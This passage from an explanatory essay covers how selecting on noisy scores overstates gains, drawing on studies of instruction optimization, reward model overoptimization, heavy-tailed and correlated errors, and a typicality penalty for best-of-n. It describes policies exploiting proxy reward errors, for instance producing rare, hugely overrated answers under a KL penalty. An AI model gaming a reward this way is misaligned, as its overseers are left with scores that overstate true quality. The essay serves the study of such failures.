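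Hu and Tang took this rule into account when they predicted how much the gains that runs accepted in their first round were overstated. With 16 items, they predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. With 64 items they predicted 3.8 and observed 3.2, and with 256 they predicted 1.3 and observed 0.1. The formula predicts the average better than it predicts particular cases. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, it predicted 7.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 12.9.

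The model also describes only the first use of the selection items. When runs later replaced an instruction they had already selected on the same 16 items, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that the overstatement is smaller because the current instruction's score already includes some luck, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. They did not isolate this cause.

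It could help explain why stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve whole runs. One rule used pilot runs to calculate something like a regressed estimate of each gain, and accepted a change only if that estimate was positive. With 16 items, its runs ended 2.1 points below those that kept the best scorer (95% confidence interval −4.3 to +0.1). Another rule chose a winner on half of the items and required it to beat the current instruction on the other half. Its runs ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance. A conventional significance test was far too strict on TREC and missed most of the available improvement.

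Hu and Tang found the same problem outside their own system. They tested GEPA, a published program for optimizing instructions, with a newer Qwen model and 16 validation items. On TREC, the gain estimated from GEPA's validation score was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the estimate was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

### Checking the winner on fresh data

A new measurement with independent error removes the overstatement on average, as the pupil's retest did. Garrabrant recommends using one proxy to choose an option and a second proxy with independent error to estimate its value.

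Hu and Tang tried this by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used for selection. In runs with 16 selection items, the system overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, and the check removed this bias. It also cut the typical error (root-mean-square) of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check required 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the run itself. Shrinking the reported gains without new data also removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points because it could not correct for luck shared by all the candidates in a run.

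An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average true gain in those runs was 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items. Items are no longer fresh once someone uses them to choose between systems. If a developer checks ten finished systems on the same 64 items and releases the one with the highest score, that score is overstated as well.

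Hu and Tang could compare the models' outputs with known correct answers. When a reward model or an AI judge scores the outputs instead, testing on new items removes the effect of luck in which items were chosen, but not a scoring bias that recurs on the new items.

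## Reward models and the limits of the simple error model

Measuring a reward model's recurring error requires the true value of many answers, and asking people for it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using another AI model in place of people. They took an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as true values. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The label always went to the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random noise, and the proxies' errors came from imperfect learning.

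Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the answering model step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, so for best-of-n it is 0.80 with 4 candidates, 1.35 with 16 and 2.43 with 1,000.

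For best-of-n, the average gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with β log d in place of βd.

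In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

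### Kelley's formula cannot explain the fall

To explain the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues derived an equation for independent, normally distributed T and E. In the symbols used here, the expected true value of an option with proxy score x is

mean of T + (x − mean of T − mean of E) × Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(E))

The fraction at the end is ρ, so when errors average zero this is Kelley's formula.

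Gao and colleagues connect α to regressional Goodhart because proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy score rises linearly with d and the gold score at first rises along a shallower line, the difference between the slopes is how much the proxy overstates the gold score per unit of d. The best-of-n formulas for normal scores support this reading, because they make both the proxy score and the true value proportional to κ(n), which stays close to 1.3d from 4 candidates (κ = 1.03) to 1,000 (κ = 3.24). But the match is loose, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They also note that causal Goodhart would look much the same in their data.

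The normal model has no term corresponding to −βd². Gao and colleagues attribute this term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

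With normal, independent error, the expected true value rises by ρ for every extra point of proxy score, however high the score. Since the gold score eventually fell, at least one of those assumptions must have failed. Regression to the mean can therefore explain why the proxies overstated the gold score, but not why the gold score declined.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as optimization proceeds. If α and β stay the same, dividing the distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. This gain comes entirely from the β term, and retraining would not reduce regressional Goodhart. They did not test this prediction.

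The normal model fits some pairs of reward models. It implies that a proxy's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers determines ρ (75% accuracy corresponds to a ρ of 0.5), so equally accurate proxies should perform equally well. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preferences flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. When the gold model was trained on unflipped data, best-of-n caused almost no decline in gold scores. When it was trained on data with 15% of preferences flipped, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, and proxies of similar accuracy behaved quite differently.

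### Heavy-tailed errors

If the true score T and the error E are both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most likely way to get a proxy score of 10 is for each to be 5, because one value of 10 is much rarer than two values of 5. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, an extreme proxy score is more likely to come from one enormous error.

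*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when T and E are independent, the effect of extreme selection depends on their tails. Suppose T has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough that the chance of E exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of it exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. The expected true value of options that score above a threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises. But if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than T's, that expected value approaches the average of all options.

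Kelley's formula can greatly overestimate the true value when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose T is standard normal and E follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a variance of 3, so ρ is 0.25. At a proxy score of 3, the expected true value is about 1.0, a little above Kelley's estimate of 0.75. At a score of 10, the expected true value falls to 0.4, while Kelley's estimate rises to 2.5. At 100, the expected true value is 0.04 and Kelley's estimate is 25.

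Heavy tails can produce a rise and fall in the true value T even when the error is independent of T, but they cannot then make selection worse than choosing at random. Under independence, a higher true value always improves an option's chance of winning, so the winner's expected true value is at least the average.

Developers often try to limit such problems by penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues showed that this offers no guarantee against heavy-tailed error. A model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score by producing rare, hugely overrated answers, even if its KL divergence is arbitrarily small and its true value is no better than the original model's.

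Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with extremely high scores found none high enough to exploit as the theory describes. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed too, since heavy tails in both T and E would have to cancel out to give light-tailed scores. If so, heavy-tailed error cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, and they suggested dependence between error and true value instead. They acknowledged that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

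The distribution of proxy scores is limited evidence because it does not show which high-scoring answers are good. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested how well different statistics predict where best-of-n would benefit from fewer candidates. The spread of the highest scores predicted this worse than chance. The true quality of the highest-scoring answers, measured on separate data, predicted it almost perfectly, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail of the score distribution separately for each prompt, but Gui and colleagues could not compare that method with their own.

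A heavy tail can also go undetected. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with heavy-tailed t-distributed errors, true value had begun to fall by 512 candidates when the errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

### When some options have noisier scores

Classical test theory requires errors to average zero at every true score, but their variance can differ between true scores. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example that meets this requirement but for which Kelley's formula fails. In their example, T is standard normal, and E is normal with a variance of 4 when T lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise.

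About 68.3% of options lie in the noisy band, so the error variance over all options is 0.683 × 4, or 2.73. The covariance between T and E is zero, so Kelley's slope is 1/(1 + 2.73), or 0.27, and a proxy score of 10 gives an estimated T of 2.7.

To find the actual average, consider how an option could score 10. It could have a true value of 10 and no error, but this is so rare that it can be ignored. Otherwise its true value t is in the band and its error is 10 − t. The relative likelihood of each t is the normal density of t times the density of that error, which is proportional to

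exp(−t²/2) × exp(−(10 − t)²/8)

Multiplying this out and dropping the constant leaves exp(2.5t − 0.625t²). This is a normal curve with mean 2 and variance 0.8, but t is restricted to values between −1 and 1. With that restriction, the mean is 0.56.

For a score x, the curve has a mean of x/5 and the same variance. As x grows, the curve's centre moves further to the right of the band, and nearly all the remaining probability lies near the band's upper edge. The expected true value therefore approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a mistake, but their point still holds because true value stays bounded in either case.

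| Proxy score | Kelley's estimate | Actual average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 5.36 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 26.8 | 0.96 |

An option that scores 2 is better on average than one that scores 20, because many options that score 2 really are worth 2, while almost every option that scores 4 or more is a mediocre one with a large positive error. The outcome would be better if the best options had noisy scores too. If every option had an error variance of 4, those scoring 10 would have an average true value of 2, because good options could also have large positive errors.

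Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for true values T within a fixed range and normal errors whose variance depends on T. As the proxy score rises, the expected true value approaches the value of T with the noisiest scores. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, selecting hard on the proxy will yield bad answers. They simulated six cases of this kind, and in four of them the true value of the selected answer peaked and then fell within 512 candidates. In the worst of these cases, best-of-n ended up below random choice. One of the failing proxies ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so high ranking accuracy does not prevent this failure.

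### When error and true value are correlated

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. It showed that which one applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Errors can also be systematically higher or lower for better options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the earlier work to errors that depend on the goal.

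If T and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected true value is still a straight line in the proxy score, but its slope is

(Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(E) + 2c)

This is the usual regression slope, Cov(T, X)/Var(X), without the assumption that c is zero. Good options tend to be overrated when c is positive and underrated when it is negative. Suppose Var(T) is 1 and Var(E) is 4. The slope is 0.2 if c is zero, but −0.25 if c is −1.5. In the second case, choosing a higher score anywhere in the range gives a worse result on average.

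A simple linear correlation between error and true value also cannot reproduce the results of Gao and colleagues. It predicts that gold scores follow a straight line as proxy scores rise, but their gold scores rose and then fell. The relationship between error and true value has to change as proxy scores rise, for example when added length improves answers at first and then stops helping.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the error depends on the goal and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tails are lighter, so light tails are reassuring only when the error is independent of the goal.

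Gui and colleagues have since found real cases that independent error cannot explain. They used public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, each labelled correct or incorrect. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by proxy score were at least as accurate as the average answer. In the other six, all on MBPP+, a test of short computer programs, they were less accurate.

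On that test, choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. The loss was 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, a much larger model. A fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32.

Since independent error cannot push the winner below the average, these three models must have tended to overrate incorrect programs. Starling-7B appears to be the same model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, which strengthens their case that dependence causes the decline. The failures were rare, but the search covered only 32 candidates, and a proxy that works at that size may still fail with 1,000.

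### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a proxy fails mainly on answers unlike those it learned from, a selector can mark such answers down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a version of best-of-n that does this. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, which came from the answering model itself. The network is accurate on familiar kinds of answer and less accurate on strange ones, so its prediction error serves as a measure of strangeness. The selector chooses the answer with the highest value of

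proxy score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers to each question from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with an open reward model called OASST. They trained the small network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

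| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K but only about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On both of the harder sets, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward score. Much of the method's success may therefore be due to how poor this reward model was. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format from near the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom.

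Unlike Kelley's formula, which pulls scores towards the group mean, this penalty lowers every unfamiliar answer's score, including those already below average. It targets extremal Goodhart, the error that Gao and colleagues associate with β. It doesn't change the ranking of equally familiar answers, so the selector still favours those that the reward model happens to overrate.
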